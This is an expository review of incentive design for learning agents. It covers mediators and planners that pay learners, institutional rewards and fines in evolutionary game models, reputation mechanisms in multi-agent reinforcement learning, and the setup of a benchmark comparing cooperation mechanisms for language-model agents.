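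When there are many possible learning rules, tracking a belief about each one takes too much computation, so the mediator first experiments to identify the rule and then steers as if its best guess were correct. Huang and colleagues tried this with ten agents, each of which could be one of three types with different degrees of greed, for 59,049 possible combinations. Greedy agents learned more slowly once payments passed a threshold, which could bring them more payments in total. Below that threshold they behaved like ordinary agents, so small payments could not distinguish the types. A mediator that had learned which payments to test identified the types with nearly 100 percent accuracy in 30 steps, while random experiments took more than 300.

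The list has to contain the true rule, because the theory gives no guarantee otherwise. In another experiment, the agents were neural networks playing a stag hunt on a grid, and the mediator saw only their recent movements. It still steered them to the stag, which suggests that a mediator doesn't always need to see the agents' policies.

In later mean-field research with Widmer, Jiawei Huang and Niao He replaced the Markovian assumption with one of low adaptive regret. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead made the stronger assumption that agents respond to each set of incentives with equilibrium behaviour. Their planner learns the agents' preferences from these responses and steers them to the social optimum. Its payments and charges balance exactly, so it needs no outside money.

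### What each assumption allows

The table runs roughly from the weakest assumption about the learner to the strongest:

| Assumption about the learner | What else the outside party needs | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret goes to zero at an unknown rate | A player in the game and the learner's payoffs | About the Stackelberg value; without the payoffs, no method always works |
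| Regret of at most C√T for each signal | Payments and signals | Learns the preferences, then gets close to the best possible result |
| Low regret over every stretch of rounds | Payments, population shares and sampled rewards | Steers large populations while changing the target |
| Ascent with two actions, or mirror ascent with known settings | A player in the game and a view of the learner's probabilities | Learns the payoffs, then gets about the Stackelberg value |
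| Markovian, with a rule from a known list | Payments, the game's payoffs and simulations | Chosen final policy within a fixed time, if the rules can be told apart |
| Equilibrium response to every incentive | A game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs | Social optimum with a balanced budget |

The order is only rough because some of the assumptions don't imply one another. A Markovian agent can have high regret, and a no-regret learner can use its whole history. Mediators that can make payments also have an advantage that doesn't depend on the learner. For a platform that can pay its users but knows little about their software, a limit on regret is probably the safest assumption.

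### Agents that anticipate the mediator

None of these assumptions covers an agent that misleads the mediator now to get better terms later. An agent might do this because it can profit, as the matcher does by hiding its preferences. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study a principal who asks an agent to report its private type in every round. The agent may lie, and the principal sees neither its actions nor its rewards.

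Their solution is a delay, which makes it less worthwhile for an agent to lie now for future rewards. To an agent that discounts the future by 10 percent per round, a benefit 44 rounds away is worth less than 1 percent of its immediate value. The agent therefore behaves almost as if only the current round mattered, and the principal can learn from its reports. The principal's total loss from not knowing the agent's preferences then grows only as about √T. More patient agents require longer delays. At a discount of 1 percent per round, the same reduction takes 459 rounds, and no delay would deter an agent that didn't discount at all.

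## An institution that subsidises cooperation in an evolving population

Some agents learn by copying others who are doing better, rather than from their own payoffs. An outside party can steer such a population by making cooperators do better than defectors. The Anh Han, Manh Hong Duong and their co-workers have calculated what this costs an institution that rewards cooperators, fines defectors or does both.

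### Copying and the intensity of selection

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, study N players who play the donation game with one another. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares its average payoff with that of another random player and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × D))

where D is how much more the other player earns. The number β is the intensity of selection, which measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. If the other player earns 0.5 more, the chance of copying is 50 percent at β = 0, 62 percent at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 10. At β = 0 copying is random, so no reward has any effect.

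Without incentives, a cooperator earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector. The second term arises because a cooperator helps everyone except itself. A subsidy of c would make a player who maximises its own payoff indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but imitators compare their payoffs with those of others, which a cooperator's help raises. The second term matters mainly in small populations.

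Players also occasionally mutate, which means that they switch strategy at random. Duong and Han assume that this is so rare that one strategy takes over the whole population before the next mutant appears. A required cooperation level of 70 percent therefore means that everybody cooperates 70 percent of the time and everybody defects the rest of the time. To reach a level ω, the institution must pay each cooperator at least

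θ₀ = c + b/(N − 1) + ln[ω/(1 − ω)] / [(N − 1)β]

per step. For levels above one half, this minimum falls as selection becomes stronger. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction, but the formula gives this one.) The institution's problem is to choose the reward, θ₀ or higher, that makes its total bill as small as possible.

### A larger reward can cost less

Duong and Han's smallest example has three players, b = 1.8 and c = 1, so cooperators start out 1.9 behind. The bill adds up all rewards from the moment a mutant appears until the population is uniform again. The mutant is equally likely to be a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators. An earlier version of the paper, Duong and Han (2021), *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, gives the expected bill for three players as

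(9θ/4) × [5 + (4u − 1)/(1 + u + u²)], where u = e^(β(θ − 1.9))

At β = 10, this gives:

| Reward per cooperator | Chance that a lone cooperator takes over | Long-run cooperation | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 17.60 |
| 1.90 | 33% | 50% | 25.65 |
| 1.94 | 48% | 70% | 26.45 |
| 2.16 | 93% | 99.5% | 25.61 |
| 2.50 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 28.18 |

An institution that needs 70 percent cooperation should pay a reward of 2.16 rather than the minimum of 1.94. The higher reward brings almost full cooperation. Each payment is 11 percent larger, but the expected number of payments falls from 13.6 to 11.9, so the total cost is 3 percent lower. With a reward close to 1.9, neither strategy has much of an advantage, so the population drifts between the two while the institution keeps paying.

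This happens only when selection is strong enough. Duong and Han prove that β has a threshold, which is 5.75 in this example and about 3.04 for 50 players. Below it, the total cost always rises with the reward, so the minimum reward is the cheapest. Above it, the cost rises, falls and then rises again as the reward increases. The proof that the cost changes direction exactly twice covers only small populations, but numerical checks extend this to 100 players. In large populations with β well above the threshold, the same reward is cheapest for every required level of cooperation between 1 and 99 percent, so an institution that wants 60 percent cooperation should offer the same reward as one that wants 95 percent.

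Cooperation costs the institution more when selection is weaker. At β = 1, reaching 70 percent cooperation requires a reward of 2.32 and costs the institution 31.6, while reaching 99.5 percent requires a reward of 4.50 and costs 53.4.

### Rewards, fines or both

In this model a fine costs the institution money, just as a reward does, and lowers a defector's payoff by the same amount. Rewards and fines of equal size therefore affect copying equally and differ only in how many players receive them. Duong and Han prove that rewards are cheaper if θ is below the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators, and fines are cheaper if it is above. When selection is weak enough for the minimum incentive to be optimal, rewards are therefore cheaper for cooperation levels below 50 percent and fines for levels above.

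Duong, Durbac and Han (2022), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, add a mixed scheme. At each step, the institution either rewards every cooperator or fines every defector, whichever costs less at the time. In the three-player example at β = 1, the bills are:

| Required cooperation | Incentive per player | Rewards only | Fines only | Mixed |
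|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.48 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 13.1 |
| 70% | 2.32 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 20.6 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 24.9 |

A mixed scheme of rewards and fines never costs more than either alone, and its advantage grows with the population size, N. The cost of using only rewards or only fines grows roughly as N² ln N, while the cost of the mixed scheme grows as N². With 100 players and very weak selection, the mixed scheme costs about 27 percent as much as either alone. It has no advantage if one of the two is at least N − 1 times as cost-effective as the other, because the institution would then always use that one.

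The mixed scheme also has a threshold above which a larger incentive can be cheaper. For three players with b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 3.67, compared with 5.46 for rewards alone.

### Paying only when cooperators are few

An institution might save money by rewarding cooperators only while there are at most t of them. Han and Tran-Thanh (2018) show in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* that the long-run level of cooperation depends only on the product of t and the reward. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, this product must be at least 147 for 99 percent cooperation. The institution can reach that level by paying 1.48 whenever both strategies are present, 5 when there are at most 30 cooperators, or 40 when there are at most 4.

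These schemes achieve the same cooperation at different costs. Han and Tran-Thanh found that an intermediate value of t was usually cheapest when β was 0.1 or lower. When β was 1, the cheapest value was the largest possible t, which means always rewarding every cooperator.

They explain the savings by saying that cooperators can maintain their numbers once they make up about 90 percent of the population. But unrewarded cooperators still earn 1.02 less than defectors, so this can work only if copying is nearly random. If the rewards stop above 90 cooperators and β = 0.1, the next nine changes are 2.5 times as likely to all go towards defection as to all go towards cooperation, so the last defectors often disappear by chance. At β = 1, the ratio is nearly 10,000, and the population keeps falling back to the point where the institution has to pay again.

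Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, analyse the extreme case in which the institution rewards a cooperator only if it is the only one. They prove that the bill then always rises with the reward, so the minimum reward is the cheapest. Their formula can be compared with the one for rewarding everyone in the three-player example, for at least 70 percent cooperation:

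| Intensity of selection β | Lowest bill, rewarding all cooperators | Lowest bill, rewarding only a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.6 | 71.7 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 107 |
| 10 | 25.6 | about 2.2 billion |

At β = 10, the reward makes a defector copy the lone cooperator almost every time. There are then two cooperators and no reward, so one of them almost always copies the remaining defector. This cycle repeats hundreds of millions of times before it ends. An institution that doesn't know β is therefore much safer rewarding every cooperator, since doing so costs only modestly more if selection is weak.

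### What the institution must observe

To reward every cooperator, the institution only needs to see who cooperates. To pay them only while their number is below a threshold t, it also needs to know whether that number has passed t. The mixed scheme requires it to know which group is cheaper to pay or fine. Duong, Han and their colleagues assume that the institution always knows the exact number of cooperators.

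The institution also has to know b, c, N and β to set the reward. Duong and Han suggest estimating β from behavioural experiments. A wrong estimate can seriously reduce cooperation. If the institution pays 1.94 in the three-player example because it estimates β at 10 when β is actually 1, it gets 52 percent cooperation instead of 70 percent.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, study players who interact only with their neighbours in a network, under weak selection and without mutation. They find that the best incentive stays constant over time, so the institution doesn't have to track the number of cooperators, although it still has to know when it has reached its target. The best incentive is also the same size for rewards and fines. Under a copying rule similar to Duong and Han's, it is 2c per interaction,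 twice the minimum needed for cooperation to spread.

Whether rewards or fines cost less depends on the initial share of cooperators. If half the population cooperates at first and the target is 99 percent, rewards cost about 18 times as much as fines. This ratio depends partly on Wang and colleagues' cost measure, which squares the spending at each moment before adding it up.

### Why mutation keeps the bill coming

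Without mutation, the institution could stop paying for good once the last defector had disappeared, because no defectors would be left to copy. In the model of Wang and colleagues, stopping at 99 percent cooperation would not be enough, because the remaining defectors would spread again. With mutation, defectors reappear and the institution has to step in each time.

In the three-player example with β = 10 and a reward of 2.16, each defector that appears among cooperators costs the institution about 21.5 on average before the population is uniform again. If one appears every 1,000 steps, the institution pays roughly 0.02 per step for as long as it wants cooperation. A mediator steering no-regret learners to an equilibrium can let its average payment fall towards zero, but the institution's average payment depends on how often mutants appear.

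The institution still pays much less than the 6.48 it would cost to reward all three cooperators at every step. It can save this money because imitators try defection on their own only through mutation. It would have to pay no-regret learners for every act of cooperation.

Duong, Durbac and Han also simulated higher mutation rates in a population of six. When the institution rewarded only a lone cooperator, it spent less as mutation became more frequent. But they stopped counting the spending once the population was uniform, so the result leaves out the cost of later mutants and doesn't show that frequent mutation saves money in the long run.

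### Other games and collective risk

In the donation game, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators is the same however many players cooperate. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, drop this restriction. They also let mutants appear more often in whichever uniform population is more common, instead of giving both an equal chance. The minimum reward has the same form as before, with the average payoff gap in place of the constant one. For three of the games they simulated with ten players, the formula gives:

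| Game | T, R, P, S | Minimum reward for 50% cooperation | Minimum reward for 99% cooperation at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 1.78 | 2.29 |
| Hawk-dove | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

The stag hunt and the hawk-dove game need the same minimum reward, but increasing the reward affects the institution's total cost differently in each. In the stag hunt, the cost rises to a peak and then drops sharply, since cooperators need little help once they are in the majority. In the hawk-dove game, the cost keeps rising. Each strategy in this game does better when it is rare, so the two can coexist for a very long time. That makes it harder to accept the assumption that one strategy takes over before the next mutant appears.

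When selection is very strong, the institution's total cost in the prisoner's dilemma depends mainly on whether the reward works, so a low cost can be a sign that the scheme is failing. With ten players, a reward too small to make cooperators better off at any point costs about 11 times θ per mutant, because lone cooperators soon disappear. A reward large enough to make them better off at every point costs 100 times θ, mostly because the institution pays nine cooperators while it waits for the last defector to switch.

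The paper also covers the collective-risk game, a common model of climate action. In the simulations, groups of five come from a population of 20. Each player starts with an endowment of 1, and cooperators give up 0.1 of it. If fewer than two members cooperate, everyone in the group has probability r of losing what they have left.

The institution can offer a smaller reward when the risk, r, is higher. At β = 10, the minimum reward for 90 percent cooperation is about 0.11 when r is 0.01, 0.064 when r is 0.3, and 0.001 when r is 0.7. At r = 0.9, the players reach that level without any reward. Duong and colleagues also found that the fall in the institution's spending at larger incentives became more pronounced as the risk increased.

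### Paying for reputation instead of actions

Han, Duong and their co-workers, like Wang and colleagues, tie incentives to players' actions rather than their reputations. Their formulas still give an estimate of what a reputation-based reward would cost. If the institution pays every player with a good reputation and misjudges one action in ten, the reward has to be 1.25 times as large, as with the mediator's payments for good judgements. In the three-player example at β = 10, the minimum reward for 70 percent cooperation rises from 1.94 to 2.43, and some of the money goes to defectors.

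A delay between an action and its reward would matter less for imitators than for no-regret learners, because an imitator that compares average payoffs over many rounds also counts rewards that arrive late.

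## Training agents with rewards set by a planner or by reputation

An institution that sets its reward by formula must know the game and how the population learns. When the agents are programs in training, a planner can instead learn which rewards to give by observing how the agents respond.

### A planner that looks one step ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a planner alongside two policy-gradient learners. In each round, the planner can reward or fine either agent up to 3 points, depending on what both agents did. It aims to maximize the agents' total payoff, excluding these rewards and fines.

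Ordinary trial-and-error learning works badly for such a planner, because payments affect that total only by changing what the agents learn. The planner therefore predicts each agent's next learning step and updates its own parameters θₚ by

Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

Here ηₚ and ηᵢ are the step sizes of the planner and of agent i, Vᵢᵖ is the expected payment to agent i, and V is the agents' total payoff from the game. The factor ∇ᵢV is the direction in which a change in agent i's policy would raise the total payoff. The factor in brackets describes how a change in payments would alter the agent's next step. The planner raises a payment if doing so would shift that step toward a higher total payoff.

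The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 plus 1 point for everyone. Suppose that the planner can only pay w for each act of cooperation, and that both agents cooperate with probability x. Each act adds 2 to the total, so with equal step sizes η for the agents the rule becomes

Δw = ηₚ × 4η[x(1 − x)]²

The planner learns nearly eight times as fast when the agents cooperate half the time as when they cooperate 10 percent of the time, so it is better to start rewarding the agents before they have settled on defection.

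Baumann and colleagues also penalize the planner slightly for its payments. With their settings, the simplified planner keeps raising the reward for cooperation until the agents cooperate about 91 percent of the time, when the penalty starts to outweigh the benefit. For a fine on defection, the same calculation gives 99.3 percent, because the planner issues few fines when few agents defect, so the penalty is small. Consistent with this, the planner in the experiment first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection, and its payments fell towards zero.

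With the planner, the agents learned to cooperate with high probability in this game and also in a stag hunt and a hawk-dove game. Without it, they failed to reach mutual cooperation in any of the three. The planner doesn't need access to the agents' internals, because it can estimate their policies from their actions. But it assumes that the agents learn by simple gradient steps, and there is no proof that it succeeds, as there is for the mediator for no-regret learners.

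In some experiments the planner could only move money between the agents. With these payoffs, that can be enough to make cooperation always better. Suppose a lone defector has to give 1.2 points to its partner. Against a cooperator, an agent then earns 3 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. No money changes hands when both agents cooperate.

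### When the planner stops

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covers the same experiments, describes a test in which the planner was active for 4,000 episodes and the agents then played another 4,000 without it. Cooperation lasted in some games but needed the planner's continued intervention in others.

The payoffs are a good guide to how the agents will behave. In the stag hunt (T = 2, S = 0), cooperating is better as long as the partner cooperates more than half the time, so the agents have no reason to stop cooperating. In the hawk-dove game (T = 3.5, S = 2), cooperating is better only while the partner cooperates less than two thirds of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating.

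Even so, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can take a long time to disappear. An agent that follows the exact gradient with their step size of 0.01 needs about 2,500 episodes to fall to 50 percent cooperation if it starts at 95 percent, but about 10,800 if it starts at 99 percent. A test of 4,000 episodes can therefore make cooperation look stable when it is slowly decaying.

### Agents that pay each other

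In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) had the agents, rather than a planner, give rewards to one another. Each agent has an ordinary policy and an incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions and outputs a reward for each of the others.

In each round of training, the recipients first update their policies using all the rewards they have received. The giver then adjusts its incentive function according to how the updated policies affect its own payoff from the environment. Yang and colleagues stress that giving a reward differs from an ordinary action in this method. It benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, whereas an ordinary action is credited with what follows in the same episode.

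In the donation game, an agent that pays its partner 1.2 to cooperate gets 3 in return, for a net gain of 1.8. Here the payment serves both the agent's own interest and the common interest. The two can conflict, because an agent that maximises its own payoff could pay a partner for behaviour that harms a third agent. Baumann's planner instead maximises everybody's payoff.

### Reputation labels that mean nothing at first

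Reputation could replace these payments, but learning agents have trouble getting a reputation system started. A good label doesn't benefit an agent until others act on it, and they gain nothing by acting on it until it predicts something. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c, so agents can learn to defect before the labels mean anything.

In 2021, Nicolas Anastassacos and co-workers trained reinforcement-learning agents with public reputation labels. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had to learn both how to interpret reputations and which norm to use when assigning them, and that cooperation did not emerge from scratch.

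One of the two remedies Anastassacos and co-workers found was to add a minority of agents with a fixed strategy, which give the labels a meaning from the start. As under an equalizer norm, helping benefits an agent at b = 3 and c = 1 only if more than a third of its partners act on the labels, but learners that begin to do so count towards that share.

The other remedy was an introspective bonus. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's reward as

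α × (actual payoff) + (1 − α) × (payoff against a copy of itself)

With b = 3 and c = 1, a constant cooperator earns 2 against a copy of itself and a constant defector earns 0. Cooperating therefore changes the reward by 2(1 − α) − α, where the first term is the bonus and the second is the weighted cost. This change is positive if α is below 2/3, so cooperation is then worthwhile even without reputations. At α = 0.8, the bonus is 0.4, only half of the weighted cost of 0.8, and reputation has to make up the rest.

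### Scaling rewards by reputation

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the two-step procedure of Yang and colleagues so that agents hand out ratings instead of payments. In their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), each agent learns one policy for choosing whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours. An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, between 0 and 1, and it trains on the reward

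[β + (1 − β)P] × (payoff from the game)

In the main experiments β is 0.6, so an agent with the worst reputation receives only 60 percent of its payoff as reward. Raters learn by comparing their results with each neighbour to their average result. The printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the training signal presumably comes from the individual differences. Raters are also penalised for disagreeing with other raters.

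The experiments used 400 agents on a square grid, each playing its four neighbours, with R = 1, P = 0 and various values of T and S. At T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, 98 percent of actions were cooperative after training. Agents that saw reputations but trained on unscaled payoffs never cooperated at those values, although they cooperated 95 percent of the time at T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. Showing agents reputations without scaling their payoffs can be enough to produce cooperation when the temptation to defect is small.

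LR2 works by changing the game that the agents train on. Defectors ended up with reputations below 0.1, while cooperators still averaged about 0.75 at T = 1.37, the strongest temptation in a series with S = −0.33. In that case, defecting against a cooperator counts as about 0.6 × 1.37 = 0.82, while cooperating counts as 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Against a defector, cooperating still counts as −0.3 and defecting as 0. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating earns a higher reward only when enough other agents cooperate.

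That fits the pattern Ren and colleagues observed on the grid. Cooperation first declined, then survived in clusters, and spread from those clusters once agents had learned to rate each other accurately. It also fits the results at different values of T and β:

| Condition (S = −0.33) | Cooperation at T = 1.30 | Cooperation at T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| LR2, β = 0.6 | 82% | 15% |
| LR2, β = 0.5 | 98% | 92% |
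| LR2, β = 0.7 | 15% | 0% |
| LR2, eight neighbours | 1% | 0% |
| LR2, 10% of agents ignore reputation | 35% | 0% |
| Fixed norm: Image Scoring | 80% | 11% |
| Fixed norm: Simple Standing | 52% | 37% |
| Fixed norm: Stern Judging | 0% | 0% |

With β = 0.7 and T = 1.37, a defector's reward counts as 0.96 and that of a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 as only 0.925, so cooperation is no longer the better choice, even among cooperators. Scaling rewards by reputation can't fully explain cooperation, because Ren and colleagues also report it at T = 2, where a badly rated defector would still receive 1.2 at β = 0.6. Agents can also see their neighbours' reputations and may treat badly rated neighbours worse.

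The learned ratings look less impressive when compared with the fixed norms. At T = 1.37, Simple Standing produced more than twice as much cooperation as LR2, although Ren and colleagues conclude that the fixed norms generally do worse than LR2, particularly when temptation is strong. LR2's results are close to Image Scoring's in both columns, which suggests that LR2's agents mostly learned to approve of cooperation and disapprove of defection.

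Song and colleagues point out a flaw when payoffs are negative. A cooperator whose partner defects in the donation game loses c, and a better reputation magnifies that loss. With c = 1 and β = 0.5, the loss counts as 0.5 for an agent with the worst reputation and as the full 1 for an agent with the best. Agents with the best reputations are therefore punished most for unreturned help, which is common while a norm is still forming.

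### Tracing influence through other agents' opinions

Lin and colleagues aim to avoid artificial rewards. Their agent trains only on its donation-game payoff, so it is hard to tell which actions increased that payoff. Suppose Alice helps Bob and Bob rates her. Carol later reads the rating and decides how much to help Alice. Carol's decision also affects her own rating, and therefore how others treat her. The effects of one action spread along many such paths, and some reach Alice much later, mixed with the effects of other events. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem.

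Standard methods estimate an action's value from the rewards that follow it, so they have to pick out this weak signal from a lot of noise. Lin and colleagues instead calculate it with the chain rule. Actions and ratings are numbers between 0 and 1, so small changes are meaningful. Along the shortest path, a little more help changes the donor's payoff, per unit of help, by

−c + b × (rise in rating per unit of help) × (rise in help received per unit of rating)

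If the product of the two slopes is exactly c/b, the gradient is zero, as it is against any equalizer.

For the longer paths, let s₁ and s₂ be the reputations of agents 1 and 2. The total effect of a change in s₁ on s₂ is

ds₂/ds₁ = ∂s₂/∂s₁ + Σₖ (∂s₂/∂sₖ)(dsₖ/ds₁)

The first term is the direct effect, which arises because agent 2 treats agent 1 differently and is rated for it. The sum covers every path whose last step goes through a third agent k. Standard software for training neural networks evaluates all paths in one backward pass, so nobody has to list them.

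The calculation depends on how the other agents act and rate, so the learner trains a neural network to imitate each of them, using only public observations. It then replays the recorded sequence of meetings with these imitations in place of the real agents and adjusts its own policies to earn more.

In the main test, the learner faced one constant defector and one cooperator whose willingness to help depended equally on its own reputation and its partner's. The test used b = 10 and c = 1. The learner had to learn whom to help and how to rate others. The reference payoff is 2.25 per interaction, which the learner gets if it and the cooperator always help each other and it never helps the defector. Helping both would earn it at most 2.

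| Method | Payoff as a share of the reference | Runs in which both policies varied with the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient | 99% | 20 of 20 |
| DPG | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 69% | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 69% | 0 of 10 |

The last three are standard methods for continuous actions. They and LR2 all settled on constant behaviour. Lin and colleagues describe this behaviour as almost no cooperation in their main text, but as constant cooperation in their appendix. They also ran LR2 with the default reward in its published code, which adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff, so the comparison doesn't test the scaled reward in the LR2 paper.

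The result depends on the setting. When each pair met only once in each role, the payoff fell to 80 percent of the reference because the learner started giving everyone the same rating. Against two opponents who followed Stern Judging, the learner needed a period of random play to collect enough data for its imitations, and even then it learned to treat good and bad recipients differently in only seven of ten runs. The benefit was also high, at ten times the cost.

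### Opponents that follow fixed norms

Lin and colleagues limit their claims to a single learner in a population that doesn't learn. Because the learner's opponents are fixed, a good reputation is guaranteed to keep its value. The 99 percent result shows that an agent can learn how an established rating system works and respond well to it, but not that the system would keep working if every agent did the same.

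In one experiment, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner earned 3.62 per round against two Stern Judging opponents, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. It periodically defected against partners in good standing and gained from this before its rating fell. Opponents that learned from their own payoffs would have a reason to stop helping it.

The learner is also poorly equipped for opponents that change. It can retrain its imitations of the other agents as new data comes in, but each update treats their rules as fixed, whereas Baumann's planner accounts for the agents' next learning step. The paper's table of experiments lists a group in which all three agents learn, but gives no results for it.

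### Populations in which everyone learns

Song and colleagues trained whole populations of agents. In their method, COOPER, agents learn how to judge others and how to act from the payoffs of the game, without reputation being added to the reward. Each agent keeps a private opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1. One neural network combines this opinion with gossip from the agent's neighbours. A second updates the opinion after a meeting, using the last two interactions with that partner, and a third chooses actions.

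During training, the action network instead receives the opinion from after the meeting, so the payoff signal can flow back through that opinion into the two networks that form opinions. A drawback is that the action network trains on information it doesn't have when it acts.

The main experiments used ten agents in a donation game with a benefit of b = 0.5 and a cost of c = 0.3. This is a much harder dilemma than the one Lin and colleagues used, since the benefit is only 1.67 times the cost. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, agents that all learned from scratch cooperated 72.6 percent of the time. Removing gossip reduced cooperation considerably, and removing the update after each meeting prevented it.

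Cooperation varied with population size and agents' starting reputations. With the same amount of training, it fell to 39.8 percent with 30 agents and 33.6 percent with 60. With ten agents, it fell to 38 percent when everyone started with the best reputation and 56 percent when everyone started with the worst. Song and colleagues suggest that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network, and that when everyone starts with the best reputation, reputations can only fall, so good and bad agents are hard to tell apart.

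A single COOPER agent also did well among agents with fixed rules. In one test, the others defected by default but cooperated with anyone whose reputation was above 0.5. The COOPER agent raised its reputation above 0.5 by cooperating. Its good opinion of the others then spread through gossip, which led them to cooperate with each other.

In self-play, when all agents could gossip with one another, they learned stranger norms. They lowered their opinion of a partner by about 1 after helping it and raised it by about 1 after refusing. They helped partners rated above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Two agents that initially rated each other 0 would therefore help each other, then refuse each other, and keep alternating.

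Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, but their example doesn't support the claim. They consider an agent that refuses in a round when it should help. It gains 0.5, then has to help without return in the next round. Their simplified rules give the following payoffs:

| Agent's behaviour | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
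| Refuses once, then follows the norm | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that refuses once only breaks even, but one that always refuses does much better. Its partner's opinion depends on what the partner did last time, so the partner keeps helping in every other round whatever the agent does. The real networks are more complicated than these rules because they also respond to the agent's own reputation. But if the rules describe them accurately, further training could undo this cooperation.

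### Who judges, and what earns a good reputation

In all these reputation systems, some of the judges also play the game, and this gives them reasons to judge inaccurately.

| System | Who assigns reputation | What reputation changes | How an agent could benefit without behaving as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and co-workers | Learners, alongside agents with a fixed strategy | How partners act | Follow whatever norm emerges, even one that doesn't reward cooperation |
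| LR2 | Neighbours, who learn how to rate | The agent's training reward | Ignore reputation and keep the full payoff |
| Reciprocity gradient | The recipient of each action | How later partners act | Defect before ratings catch up, or rate others dishonestly |
| COOPER | Every agent privately, with gossip | How partners act | Spread false gossip, or exploit a weak norm |

Rating others dishonestly can be the best response. When Lin and colleagues' learner faced opponents who simply passed on what they observed, it learned to give everyone the highest rating, because opponents with better reputations received more help and became more generous towards the learner. When Song and colleagues let COOPER agents manipulate their gossip, cooperation dropped from 72.6 to 47 percent.

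By a rough calculation, delayed ratings are less of a problem in LR2. Suppose an agent with a perfect reputation has four cooperative neighbours, T = 1.37 and β = 0.6, and each round's ratings make up half of its new reputation, as in the published code. If it defects once, its reputation falls to 0.5, and its reward that round is 4 × 1.37 × 0.8 = 4.38 points instead of 4. It then loses a total of 0.8 points while its reputation recovers, which is more than the 0.38 points it gained by defecting.

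However, that penalty applies only in training. An agent that defects still receives the full 1.37 from each neighbour, so a developer who cares about actual earnings has a reason to leave out the scaling. The experiment in which a tenth of the agents ignored reputation shows how much damage this can do. A platform could apply the penalty outside training by withholding up to 40 percent of a badly rated agent's income, which would make its ratings work like the fines of Baumann's planner. It would then have to prevent the agents who supply the ratings from manipulating them.

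## Language-model agents under reputation, mediation and contracts

A language-model agent needs no special training to play a new game. It reads the rules, usually reasons about them in writing, and chooses an action. Researchers can therefore compare how the same agent behaves under different rules. Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and their co-workers did this in *CoopEval* and found that contracts between the players produced the most cooperation and reputation the least.

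### Four games and four mechanisms

The six agents tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points.

The first of the four games is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 plus 1 point for everyone. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If not, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust 4 more points to a partner, who quadruples them, while the partner decides whether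 to share the proceeds.

The four mechanisms change these games in different ways:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent and see their last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round. In the simple version, an agent sees its partner's last three rounds. In the fuller version, it also sees the records of the players its partner met, and of the players they met.
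- **Mediation:** an agent can hand over its move to a mediator, which acts for it by a published rule. Unlike the mediators in earlier sections, this one pays nobody.
- **Contracts:** players agree to transfer points to one another depending on what each of them does. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect. *CoopEval* ran each combination three times, totaling more than 50,000 decisions.

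### Why each mechanism can work

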